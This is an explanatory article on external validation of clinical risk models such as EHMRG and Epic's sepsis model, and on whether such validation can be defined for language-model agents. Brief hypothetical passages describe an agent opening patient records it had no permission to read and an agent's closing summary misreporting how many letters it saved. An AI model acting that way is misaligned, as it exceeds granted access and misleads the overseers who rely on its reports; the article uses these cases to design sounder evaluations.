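# External validation of predictive models and of language-model agents: what carries over and what does not

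## What external validation is, and how an agent differs from a predictive model

External validation means testing a finished predictive model on data from people, places or times that its developers did not use to build it. Much of the literature on it comes from medicine, where a hospital considering a risk score wants to know whether the score works outside the place that produced it. Hospitals and other organisations have since begun to use agents, which are systems in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, often with software tools, to complete a request. An agent can also work in one place and fail in another, so a comparable test would be useful. It is an open question whether anyone can define one, and the answer depends a good deal on what external validation measures for predictive models.

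A predictive model takes a defined set of inputs and returns one defined output, such as the probability that a patient will die within seven days. It may be a neural network or a points table that a nurse adds up by hand. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of new clinical models at about 10,000 a year. The target population is the people on whom clinicians intend to use the model. The label is the recorded true outcome (died, or did not) against which a researcher scores each prediction.

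### One risk score, from development to use

When a patient arrives at an emergency department with acute heart failure, a sudden worsening in the heart's ability to pump, doctors have to decide whether to admit them or send them home. The Emergency Heart Failure Mortality Risk Grade (EHMRG) is a score meant to help with that decision. *Performance of Emergency Heart Failure Mortality Risk Grade in the Emergency Department* (Garg, Pekmezaris and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers built it from the records of about 12,500 patients who had come to 86 hospitals in Ontario between 2004 and 2007. The score uses ten facts available soon after arrival, including age, blood pressure, heart rate, arrival by ambulance, active cancer and a few blood tests. To develop the score, the researchers found the weight for each fact that made the total track deaths within seven days as closely as possible.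 An abnormal level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, multiplied the odds of death by 2.75.

Weights chosen this way always fit the patients used to develop the model a little too well, because some of the patterns in their data are due to chance. Internal validation checks for this within the same patient population. The developers may test the model on patients they held back, or they may refit it many times on random resamples of the data and see how far its performance drops. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022), a review of published advice, treats internal validation as the minimum for any model and discourages simple splitting of the data.

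The usual measure is the c-statistic, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. EHMRG scored 0.81 on the patients used to build it and 0.83 on a separate group from the same study.

External validation takes the model outside that population. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes temporal validation, usually at the same location in a different period, from geographic validation at a different location. EHMRG has more or less had both. *Prospective Validation of the Emergency Heart Failure Mortality Risk Grade* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested the published seven-day score, without refitting, on 1,983 patients at nine hospitals. The hospitals were again in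 Ontario, but the patients came between 2010 and 2015. Physicians had to enter their own risk estimate before the software would display the score. EHMRG reached a c-statistic of 0.81, against 0.71 for the physicians. That is a good result, but the review of methodological guidance ranks temporal validation as a weak form of external validation, and several of the score's developers ran this study.

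The evidence from other places is harder to interpret. In New York, Garg and colleagues reported a c-statistic of 0.772 on 3,320 visits to eight emergency departments. However, they fitted a new model to the New York data, with new weights for the ten facts and the EHMRG risk bands added, so the figure does not describe the score as a doctor elsewhere would use it. *Implementation of EHMRG Risk Model in an Italian Population of Elderly Patients* (2022) is closer to a direct test of the score. On 439 patients in an internal medicine department, the score had a c-statistic of 0.75 for death during the hospital stay and 0.83 for death in the first seven days. The seven-day outcome is closer to what the score was built to predict.

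All these studies had few deaths. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. The later Ontario study had 39 deaths within seven days and the New York study 69, while the Italian study had 45 over the whole hospital stay.

The last stage is the impact study, which tests whether patients do better when clinicians use the model. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, point out that researchers rarely get this far, so external validation becomes the de facto final test before use. Heart failure is one exception. Ten Ontario hospitals switched, on staggered dates assigned at random, from usual care to a system in which an algorithm of the same kind sorted patients by their risk of death, and low-risk patients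 went home early with rapid follow-up at a clinic. Within 30 days, 12.1% of patients under the new system had died or been hospitalized for a cardiovascular cause, compared with 14.5% under usual care. The trial tested the sorting and the clinic together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the algorithm.

Good prediction does not guarantee a gain of this sort. The HOSPITAL score uses seven facts available at discharge to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days for a reason that better care might have prevented. *International Validity of the “HOSPITAL” Score to Predict 30-day Potentially Avoidable Readmissions* (Donzé, Williams and colleagues, 2016) tested it on 117,065 discharges in four countries and found a c-statistic of 0.72. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk of Readmission* (Donzé, John and colleagues,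 2023) used a simplified version to select 1,386 higher-risk patients in Switzerland. Half of them, chosen at random, received extra teaching, a medication check and follow-up calls. Within 30 days, 21% of this group had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19% of the others. Since everyone in the trial had a raised score, the result is evidence against the extra care but does not bear on the score's accuracy. Still, a hospital that had adopted the score and the extra care together would have gained nothing measurable. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* (Po, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that ranking patients by risk does not identify which of them a given intervention will help.

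### What the accuracy figures mean

The c-statistic measures discrimination, which is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. It does not measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. If a programming error halved every probability a model returned, the ranking and the c-statistic would stay the same, but calibration would suffer. In a well-calibrated model, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Calibration matters whenever a decision depends on the predicted risk itself. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who offers a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates risk, the doctor will perform many unnecessary biopsies.

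Many hospitals set a cutoff above which the predicted risk triggers an alarm, and three more measures then apply. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition for whom the alarm sounds. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it stays silent. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right, which is what the staff who answer them experience. A lower cutoff catches more true cases but produces more false alarms.

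Positive predictive value also depends on something outside the model, namely how common the condition is. Suppose an alarm has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 patients of whom 10%, or 100, have the condition. It sounds for 80 of those 100. It also sounds for a tenth of the 900 others, which adds 90 false alarms. So 80 of 170 alarms are right, or 47%. Now move the same alarm to a hospital where only 2% have the condition. It sounds for 16 of the 20 true cases and for 98 of the 980 others, and only 14% of alarms are right. In general:

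positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The model is the same in both hospitals, but in the second a nurse answers about seven alarms to find one patient who needs help.

The Italian figures for EHMRG are a real example. At the cutoff that worked best, sensitivity was 71.1% and specificity 72.8%, and 10.3% of the 439 patients died in hospital. That means about 32 true alarms and 107 false ones, a positive predictive value of 23.0%. In a group where 2% die, the seven-day rate in New York, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about one alarm in twenty right. Even that estimate is probably too high, because the cutoff was the best one for the Italian patients. Sensitivity and specificity may also change in a new population, although this calculation assumes they don't. For instance, any model is less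 able to tell patients apart when they are more alike.

### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a change in the cases a system meets or in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Both kinds seem to have affected EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its predictions had gone from about a third above the actual death rate to nearly three times that rate. Predicted risk rose because patients were older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, while deaths fell, plausibly because anaesthesia and surgery had improved. The c-statistic, which measures discrimination, showed no systematic decline,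 so anyone monitoring discrimination alone would have missed the problem.

Measurement can shift too, when a laboratory changes its equipment or a clinic starts recording something more carefully. Acting on a model's predictions can also change the outcomes. If doctors give early treatment to patients the model rates as high-risk and the treatment works, fewer of those patients die than predicted, and the model looks miscalibrated.

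Youssef and colleagues add that some models use facts about how a hospital runs as well as about the patient's body. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because care and record-keeping differ so much. Performance does vary between sites, often widely, so Van Calster and colleagues regard any single external validation as evidence about one setting at one time. In all these cases, though, the formula stays fixed even as patients and hospitals change, and a researcher can always run it again on new patients.

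### How an agent handles one request

A clinic manager might type "find patients overdue for follow-up and draft the letters". Before this request reaches the language model, the surrounding software puts standing instructions in front of it, written by the clinic or its supplier, along with a description of each available tool. One tool might search the appointment system, another open a patient's record and another save a document. The model then generates text. If that text is a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to put into it, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The cycle repeats until the model generates a closing message instead of a call, or until the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

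The agent's first call might search for patients with no visit in the past twelve months. The manager never mentioned twelve months, and the clinic's own rule may be six for some conditions and twenty-four for others. The search returns 240 names, an intermediate result, and any mistakes in it carry into every later step. The agent then makes further calls to open the records, and drops a patient who has moved away and another with a booking next week. It keeps one who died in the spring, because the death is recorded only in a scanned letter that the search tool does not cover. Then it drafts the letters, saves them to a folder and ends with a short summary.

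The agent leaves the clinic with a final state: the letters that now exist, the people they would go to, and any changes to the records. The agent's closing summary may not match this state. If the summary gives a total of 238 letters and the folder holds 231, the correct count is 231. A run is the whole attempt, including every action. A second run of the same request could begin with a different search and produce a different set of letters, since language models usually choose their words partly at random.

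So the language model by itself does not settle what the agent does. The thing that a clinic would have to test is the configured system, which consists of:

- a particular version of the foundation model, the general-purpose language model that usually comes from an outside vendor;
- the instructions, including any policy documents that the clinic supplies with them;
- the tools and the descriptions of them that the model receives;
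- the data that the agent can read, and the data that it can alter;
- the surrounding software, which runs the tool calls, limits the steps, shortens long histories and may stop to ask a person for approval;
- settings such as the amount of randomness in the choice of words.

If the clinic writes its own follow-up intervals into the instructions, or lets the agent send letters as well as save them, it has a different configured system built on the same foundation model.

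Five contrasts with a score like EHMRG matter for the question of validation:

1. A predictive model accepts a fixed set of inputs, whereas an agent accepts any request that a user can put into words.
2. Each prediction has a label to check it against, but a letter can be acceptable in many versions and often has no recorded right answer.
3. A published score stays as it is until someone edits it, while the vendor of a foundation model can alter or withdraw it during a clinic's use.
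4. A predictive model returns one output for each case, and an agent takes many steps that depend on the results of earlier ones.
5. Developers usually have to refit a predictive model to change its behaviour, whereas a few new sentences in the prompt, the text of instructions that the model receives, can change an agent's.

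## Field studies of predictive models: what they taught about validation

A score like EHMRG is easier to validate than an agent, and also easier than many of the predictive models already in hospitals. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented of these harder cases. Sepsis is a severe response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often cannot tell at the time whether a patient has it. More than half of US hospitals use electronic records software from Epic Systems, which built the model into that software to recalculate each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before independent researchers had tested it properly.

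### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

In 2021 Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They compared the model's scores for 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 with the patients' records, which showed that sepsis had developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model's c-statistic, or AUROC, was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

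At the alert cutoff the researchers examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. About 12% of alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of those patients had not received them, so the model could have helped in about 7% of sepsis cases at most.

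Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures seems to come from how sepsis was labelled. Epic developed its model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics. Singh and colleagues used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and left out scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own definitions. The Michigan result is therefore only weak evidence that moving to a new hospital made the model worse, and better evidence that Epic had built it to predict the wrong thing, sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

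This timing problem was severe. The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they already suspect an infection. Another Michigan team later tested the model using only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, and its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the c-statistic fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the team counted only predictions from before treatment.

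Epic disputed the 2021 study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company also told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals could tailor the model to their own practice (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). A hospital can move the cutoff, but that could not have raised the c-statistic of 0.63, which does not depend on the cutoff.

Other external validations of the same model have produced c-statistics from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The highest figure comes from researchers who identified sepsis by diagnosis codes, and the lowest from the test that stopped at the start of treatment. Much of the range therefore reflects how researchers set up their tests. The model's performance also varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's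 *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, covering more than 800,000 patient encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

### A second version, trained at each hospital

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It had started work in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, so the new version was not simply a response to the study. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Epic also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

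Local training changes what a validation tests. Epic supplies the list of inputs, the type of model and the training settings, and the model is then trained on data from each health system's past patients. Two health systems therefore run different models under the same name. Researchers who compare them are testing the training procedure, and a good result in one place does not guarantee that the procedure will work with another hospital's data.

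Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. It had a higher c-statistic than the original at every site. However, the sites still differed a good deal, even though each had trained the model on its own patients:

| Health system | c-statistic | Cutoff needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
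|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

A hospital cannot simply copy another's cutoff for these scores, which run from 0 to 100. With Emory's cutoff of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer.

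Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis model's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining 70%, so it gave a usable warning in about 42% of all cases. The same calculation for Emory gives 54%.

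The results also depend on whether researchers count each patient or each score as one prediction. At Michigan, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at some point in their stay. A nurse who receives an alert may care more about the next few hours, and only about one in 69 scores above the cutoff came within four hours of sepsis onset.

Dutta and colleagues tested one model on the same patients under different definitions of sepsis. They used a locally trained copy of the new version and ran it on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The c-statistic was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for hospital quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. This range of 0.09 is almost as wide as the 0.10 range between the four health systems that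 Wong and colleagues compared. Two reports could therefore give different c-statistics for the same scores on the same patients.

Dutta and colleagues also hid the scores from clinicians, which is known as silent running. The Sepsis-3 label depends partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the label that makes it look correct. The alerts in the four-system study were live, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version, which is somewhat reassuring. In the silent test, the model did about as well on Sepsis-3 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first antibiotics or blood cultures. Its c-statistic fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactic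 acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. So the new version depends less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did, but probably still depends on them somewhat.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Researchers disagreed about how accurate the sepsis model was. Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy had a better record on accuracy, and its problems had other causes. Specialists can detect this disease, which damages the retina and can lead to blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. In the Thai clinics, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an ophthalmologist for review. Nurses varied in how well they could judge the images, as Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) describe in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Automatic readings were expected to be faster and more consistent.

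Researchers had already compared an algorithm of this kind with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable, meaning clear enough to assess. Beede and colleagues then watched the system in use at eleven clinics, interviewed nurses, and found that clinics could not count on getting clear images. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that some rooms were poorly lit and that the system rejected blurred photographs as ungradable. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* adds that the clinics had slow networks and that some patients faced a new appointment or a long journey.

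Suppose 1,000 people come for screening, 100 have the disease, and a fifth of all photographs are too poor to grade. A model that detects 95% of disease in gradable photographs would find 76 of the 100 cases. If the clinic referred everyone with an ungradable photograph to a specialist, it would find 96, but it would also refer 180 people without the disease. The published sensitivity would be 95% either way. The missing blood counts in the sepsis study raise the same problem, because patients whom a model cannot score are left out of its accuracy figures.

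Beede and colleagues used observation and interviews, so their study explains how the problems arose but does not establish how much disease the clinics missed. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study, measured accuracy during live screening of 7,651 patients in the Thai programme and found it was 94.7% for disease that threatened sight. Retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and the programme referred patients with ungradable images as well as those with signs of disease. The two results are compatible because, even though the model could grade good photographs, whether a patient benefited also depended on conditions in the room, the network connection and what the clinic did when the system could not grade an image.

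### Why no model is ever simply validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that an external validation is evidence about one setting at one time, because patients and measurements differ between places and both change over time.

One model predicted which COVID-19 patients would die in hospital. When researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries, its performance varied widely. The average c-statistic was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval, the range in which researchers expect a new group's result to fall, ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration varied even more. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that adopted the model might therefore see anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted deaths to nearly twice as many.

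A model's c-statistic can fall at a new site because the patients there are more alike, even if the model has learned nothing false. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 cardiovascular disease models in which the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. It rose to 0.68 when researchers adjusted for differences between the development and external patients, so the greater similarity among the new patients explained about a third of the drop.

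Differences in how patients are measured can also inflate a model's apparent accuracy. A neural network for spotting hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. The test images came from the same hospitals as the training images, so both reflected any habits of those hospitals. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, weight and symptoms, the c-statistic dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the type of scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, close to guessing. The network had apparently learned much about which scanners and orders are associated with fractures. Internal validation would not reveal this, and external validation would do so only if the new hospital used its scanners differently.

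Labels also vary with the person who assigns them. Seven expert radiologists looked at 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A model tested against one radiologist's labels could easily get a different score against another's.

Models for predicting kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals repeated the EuroSCORE pattern. Between 2003 and 2012, they kept ranking patients by risk about equally well but increasingly overestimated that risk.

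Van Calster and colleagues object to calling a model validated because its c-statistic exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, a practice they consider to have no scientific basis. They also question journals that require one external validation in every paper on a new model, since developers may then report whichever site gave a favourable result. They prefer testing at many sites and reporting how much performance varies, followed by a local test before use and monitoring afterwards. They would find good results from dozens of varied places reassuring, but not a guarantee that the model will work in the next one.

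### Recurring local validation

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals. They call this recurring local validation. The idea comes from software companies, which routinely monitor the models they run and retrain them when performance drops.

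A hospital would first run the model on its past records, or skip this step if it had no suitable ones. It would then run the model silently on current patients and compare the output with what happened to them. It would use the data from this silent period to adjust the model, which could help even if the period was short. After the model went live, the hospital would keep checking and retraining it.

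One reason to test a model at each hospital that will use it is that vendors sell the same product to very different hospitals. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will buy the model. Youssef and colleagues also point out that clinicians respond differently to the same recommendation. A test on records from elsewhere cannot measure how a hospital's own staff will react, or whether the model will disrupt their work.

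The sepsis studies support much of this, since cutoffs and accuracy differed between hospitals even after local training. They also show some limits, because a small hospital may not have enough cases. The two small rural hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system had 19 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months, under the Medicare definition. At that rate they would need well over two years to reach 100 cases, the lower end of the rule of thumb for an external validation. By then the model or the patients might have changed.

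Silent running measures a model's accuracy without disturbing care, but it cannot show whether the model helps patients, because nobody acts on the output. Showing that requires a live test, in which the model's alerts may begin to affect the labels. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts and could not switch them off. The repeat tests may therefore be harder to interpret than the first one. Retraining also produces a new model, which the hospital then needs fresh data to test.

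### What external validation is still good for

Mansmann and Ön (2025) argue in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* that the main problem is too little external validation. In their view, most models never get beyond development, and some enter practice after little more than a technical check. They want the organisations that write clinical guidelines to require external validation and impact studies, and suggest that researchers with small datasets should test an existing model before building another.

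Mansmann and Ön's example is PHREND, which predicts which drug will work best for a person with multiple sclerosis. Its developers used a German patient registry, and it is now a certified medical device. Mansmann, Ön and colleagues built a model by the same method on a large French dataset and got similar results. This supports the method, but it doesn't directly test PHREND or show whether patients do better when doctors follow the advice. Mansmann and Ön calculate that a trial to detect a rise in treatment success from 65% to 70% would need 1,380 patients in each group and might take four years.

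Local testing cannot easily replace evidence from other sites. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model needs to know how it has done elsewhere, since the hospital's own test comes later and costs money. Comparing sites can also reveal patterns that no single hospital would see. For example, Wong and colleagues found that the new sepsis model did better where more cases began in the emergency department. Hospitals also often skip the local test. Wong and colleagues note that many have adopted sepsis tools without one, and it took an independent study to expose the weakness of a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using.

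Targeted validation, a term from Sperrin and colleagues (2022), is a compromise between these positions. It means testing a model in its intended population and setting. On this view, how well the test data match the intended use matters more than how much they differ from the development data. A hospital that develops a model on its own patients, for its own patients, may learn more from a careful internal validation than from a test in another country. A vendor with customers in 40 states needs tests in many kinds of hospital. Local validation is then external validation on the right data, at least when the model was developed elsewhere.

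### Five lessons to try on agents

It would be a mistake to fault agents for lacking a universal certificate of validity, because predictive models never had one. A good external validation gave evidence about a particular model in a particular place and period, for a particular use and against a particular label. The fair question is how much of that evidence researchers can get for an agent, and these are the lessons to carry into it:

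1. Settle the label before comparing scores. Dutta and colleagues changed only the definition of sepsis and moved the c-statistic from 0.85 to 0.94.
2. Test the system at the moment when its answer could still be useful. The original Epic model looked much better when researchers counted scores from after doctors had begun to act.
3. Count the cases that the system cannot handle. Beede and colleagues saw what happened to patients whose photographs the Thai system rejected, which a test on gradable images would have missed.
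4. Expect results to differ between sites, and report the spread as well as the average. The COVID-19 model that Van Calster and colleagues describe did respectably on average and could still have been badly wrong at the next hospital.
5. Test locally before use and again afterwards, as Youssef and colleagues propose, but remember that a system in use can change the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Wong and colleagues faced this problem with live sepsis alerts.

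## Conceptual arguments: can external validation be defined for an agent?

The lessons from sepsis alerts and retinal screening are of use here only if external validation means something definite for an agent. Some writers doubt that it does. Their doubts are easier to judge once it is clear what a validation study estimates, which is a quantity with three arguments:

V(s, P, m) = the expected score m of runs by the configured system s on tasks and surroundings drawn from the population P

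Suppose hospital A has an agent that reads the records of discharged patients and lists every follow-up test that a doctor recommended but nobody booked. Hospital B wants to use it too. B would keep the same foundation model but write a new prompt, because its doctors use different abbreviations and its scan reports are in a different part of the record. Here, a task is one patient's record, and the surroundings are the software and data that the agent can reach while it works. The measure m could be 1 for a run whose list matches one that two clinicians drew up beforehand, and 0 otherwise. If V is 0.92 at hospital A, the agent gets the whole list right in 92% of runs.

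Chance enters twice, in which record comes up and in what the agent happens to do with it. In symbols, with x for a task and its surroundings and r for a run:

V(s, P, m) = E<sub>x from P</sub> [ E<sub>r from s(x)</sub> [ m(r, x) ] ]

The inner average is over repeated runs on one record, and the outer average is over records.

A predictive model is a special case. EHMRG is a fixed function f that returns the same risk whenever someone enters the same ten facts, so a run is the number f(x) and the inner average is unnecessary. The measure compares f(x) with the label y. If it squares the difference, V is the average of (f(x) − y)². The c-statistic needs a small extension because it scores pairs of patients. An external validation keeps f and m fixed and estimates V on a population that the developers did not use.

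If a study draws n tasks at random and runs the agent k times on each, the variance of its estimate is B/n + W/(nk), where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. Extra runs shrink only the second term, so a hospital that tests an agent a hundred times on each of 20 records still has evidence from only 20 records. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has as a main aim keeping these two kinds of uncertainty apart. It distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, which corresponds to V. NIST's *New Report* explains that two models may differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider universe.

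An evaluator also has to define s. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the amount of text an agent may generate, which stops some runs early. The limit makes the test invalid as a measure of the agent's general capacity for cyberattacks. The test is still valid for the one configuration that includes the limit, but the result may not apply to an agent with a higher limit.

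*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) proposes a fuller record for every result: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The object and most of the conditions belong to s, and the outcome belongs to m. The period limits both s and P because versions and cases change.

### What the five contrasts do to V

P is hard to define for an agent because an agent accepts so many kinds of request. It is easy to say which patients EHMRG is for, but if hospital B bought a general assistant for its staff, it would have no comparable rule for deciding which requests to include in a test and how often each kind should appear.

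Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) raised this objection before today's agents existed, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They directed it at ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tasks. Researchers had come to treat the two as measures of general vision and general language understanding. GLUE's creators picked its tasks from 30 proposals gathered informally from colleagues, and filtered them partly by licensing and file format. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, 45% of images came from the United States and about 1% from China. A bigger collection would not solve the problem, because no finite set of tasks is a sample from "everything". Raji and colleagues recommend testing specific tasks in stated contexts instead.

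A claim that an agent is generally useful, then, differs in kind from a claim about a risk score, because nobody can say what P is, but a claim about a stated use differs only in degree. Reynolds imagines a law firm that allows an agent to handle only two types of employment question. Each request must be in English, concern Ontario law and supply the relevant dates and facts. Hospital B could similarly limit its agent to patients discharged from its medical wards, with one fixed request per patient.

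A written rule does not stop staff from asking for other things, though. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, give the example of a model validated for summarising medical literature. If a user enters a patient's details, it may offer a diagnosis without any warning that it has not been tested for that. Either the software has to block requests outside the rule, or the test has to include the requests staff actually send.

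The lack of a recorded right answer is a problem for m, but the difference looks like one of degree, since the label for sepsis was contested too. The best reply is to settle the standard before anyone sees the agent's output. In Reynolds's law firm, two lawyers independently list the authorities that each memo must cite. They record their disagreements and mark the cases they cannot settle as disputed. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, a paper on language-model applications in finance, similarly want institutions to decide what counts as correct, incomplete or unsafe before they choose a metric. Grading an agent's work still takes more effort. Once a hospital has recorded who died within seven days, it can score any number of risk models against that record with little extra work, whereas someone has to grade every new letter or memo.

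An agent's many steps also complicate m. A run can end with a correct list even though the agent opened records it had no permission to read. Payzun and colleagues therefore recommend three levels of evidence: the final output, partial information such as the passages the agent retrieved, and the full trace of tool calls. The formula allows for this because m scores the whole run, so m can be 0 for a correct list that the agent produced by forbidden means. Early errors lower the expected score, but V still has a definite value, so in this respect agents differ from predictive models in degree.

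However, averages can hide changes in individual scores. Reynolds cites an experiment that made 32 comparisons, each testing a model on a benchmark with and without irrelevant text added to the questions. In the median comparison, the average score moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven. A hospital that saw only the averages would conclude that the irrelevant text made no difference, so it should report V separately for important groups of cases and list the worst failures.

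The last two contrasts, changes by the vendor and changes to the prompt, concern s. Strictly, neither makes V undefined, because the estimate belongs to the system the hospital tested, and a new version is a new s. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise lists AI system versions, alongside populations, tasks and organizations, among the things a result may or may not generalise to. Hospital B can ask its vendor to keep one version available and to give notice of changes, and it can retest after each change.

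Vendors change predictive models too, as Epic did, so in principle this is a difference of degree. In practice it may be a difference in kind, because once a vendor withdraws a hosted model, nobody can repeat the test that justified its use.

There is some direct evidence on how well prompts transfer between settings. In *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?*, Lin, Sun and Zhang (2026) distilled written guidance in one setting and added it, unchanged, to an agent's prompt in another. The guidance helped on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. On TAU2-Bench, which simulates customer service, guidance from a matching domain had a modest average advantage, but only one of 135 individual transfers had an effect that survived correction for multiple comparisons. In one case on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of web research questions, the guidance kept some of its value, but the agent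 repeated searches, stopped late and cost much more. Lin and colleagues conclude that even guidance written for the new setting needs testing there.

A new prompt also makes a change in results harder to explain. Write s<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>A</sub> for the system and patients at hospital A, and s<sub>B</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> for those at B. If both hospitals use the same m, the difference between them splits into two parts:

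V(s<sub>B</sub>, P<sub>B</sub>) − V(s<sub>A</sub>, P<sub>A</sub>) = [V(s<sub>A</sub>, P<sub>B</sub>) − V(s<sub>A</sub>, P<sub>A</sub>)] + [V(s<sub>B</sub>, P<sub>B</sub>) − V(s<sub>A</sub>, P<sub>B</sub>)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new patients and records, and the second is the effect of the new configuration. The second bracket is zero for a risk score that nobody has refitted. Suppose the agent scores 92% at A, 78% at B with A's prompt and 88% at B with the new prompt. The score then falls 14 points with the move and rises 10 with the new prompt. If B measured only the 88%, it might conclude that the agent had transferred well, when the good result depended on B's own prompt. B may be unable to measure the 78%, because A's tools may not run on B's records software.

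*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compares sixteen configurations and warns against expecting its pass rates or its ranking of them to transfer to other settings. Both depend on all three arguments: the mix of tasks (P), the strictness of the checker (m), and the model family and serving software (s).

### When the agent changes its own test cases

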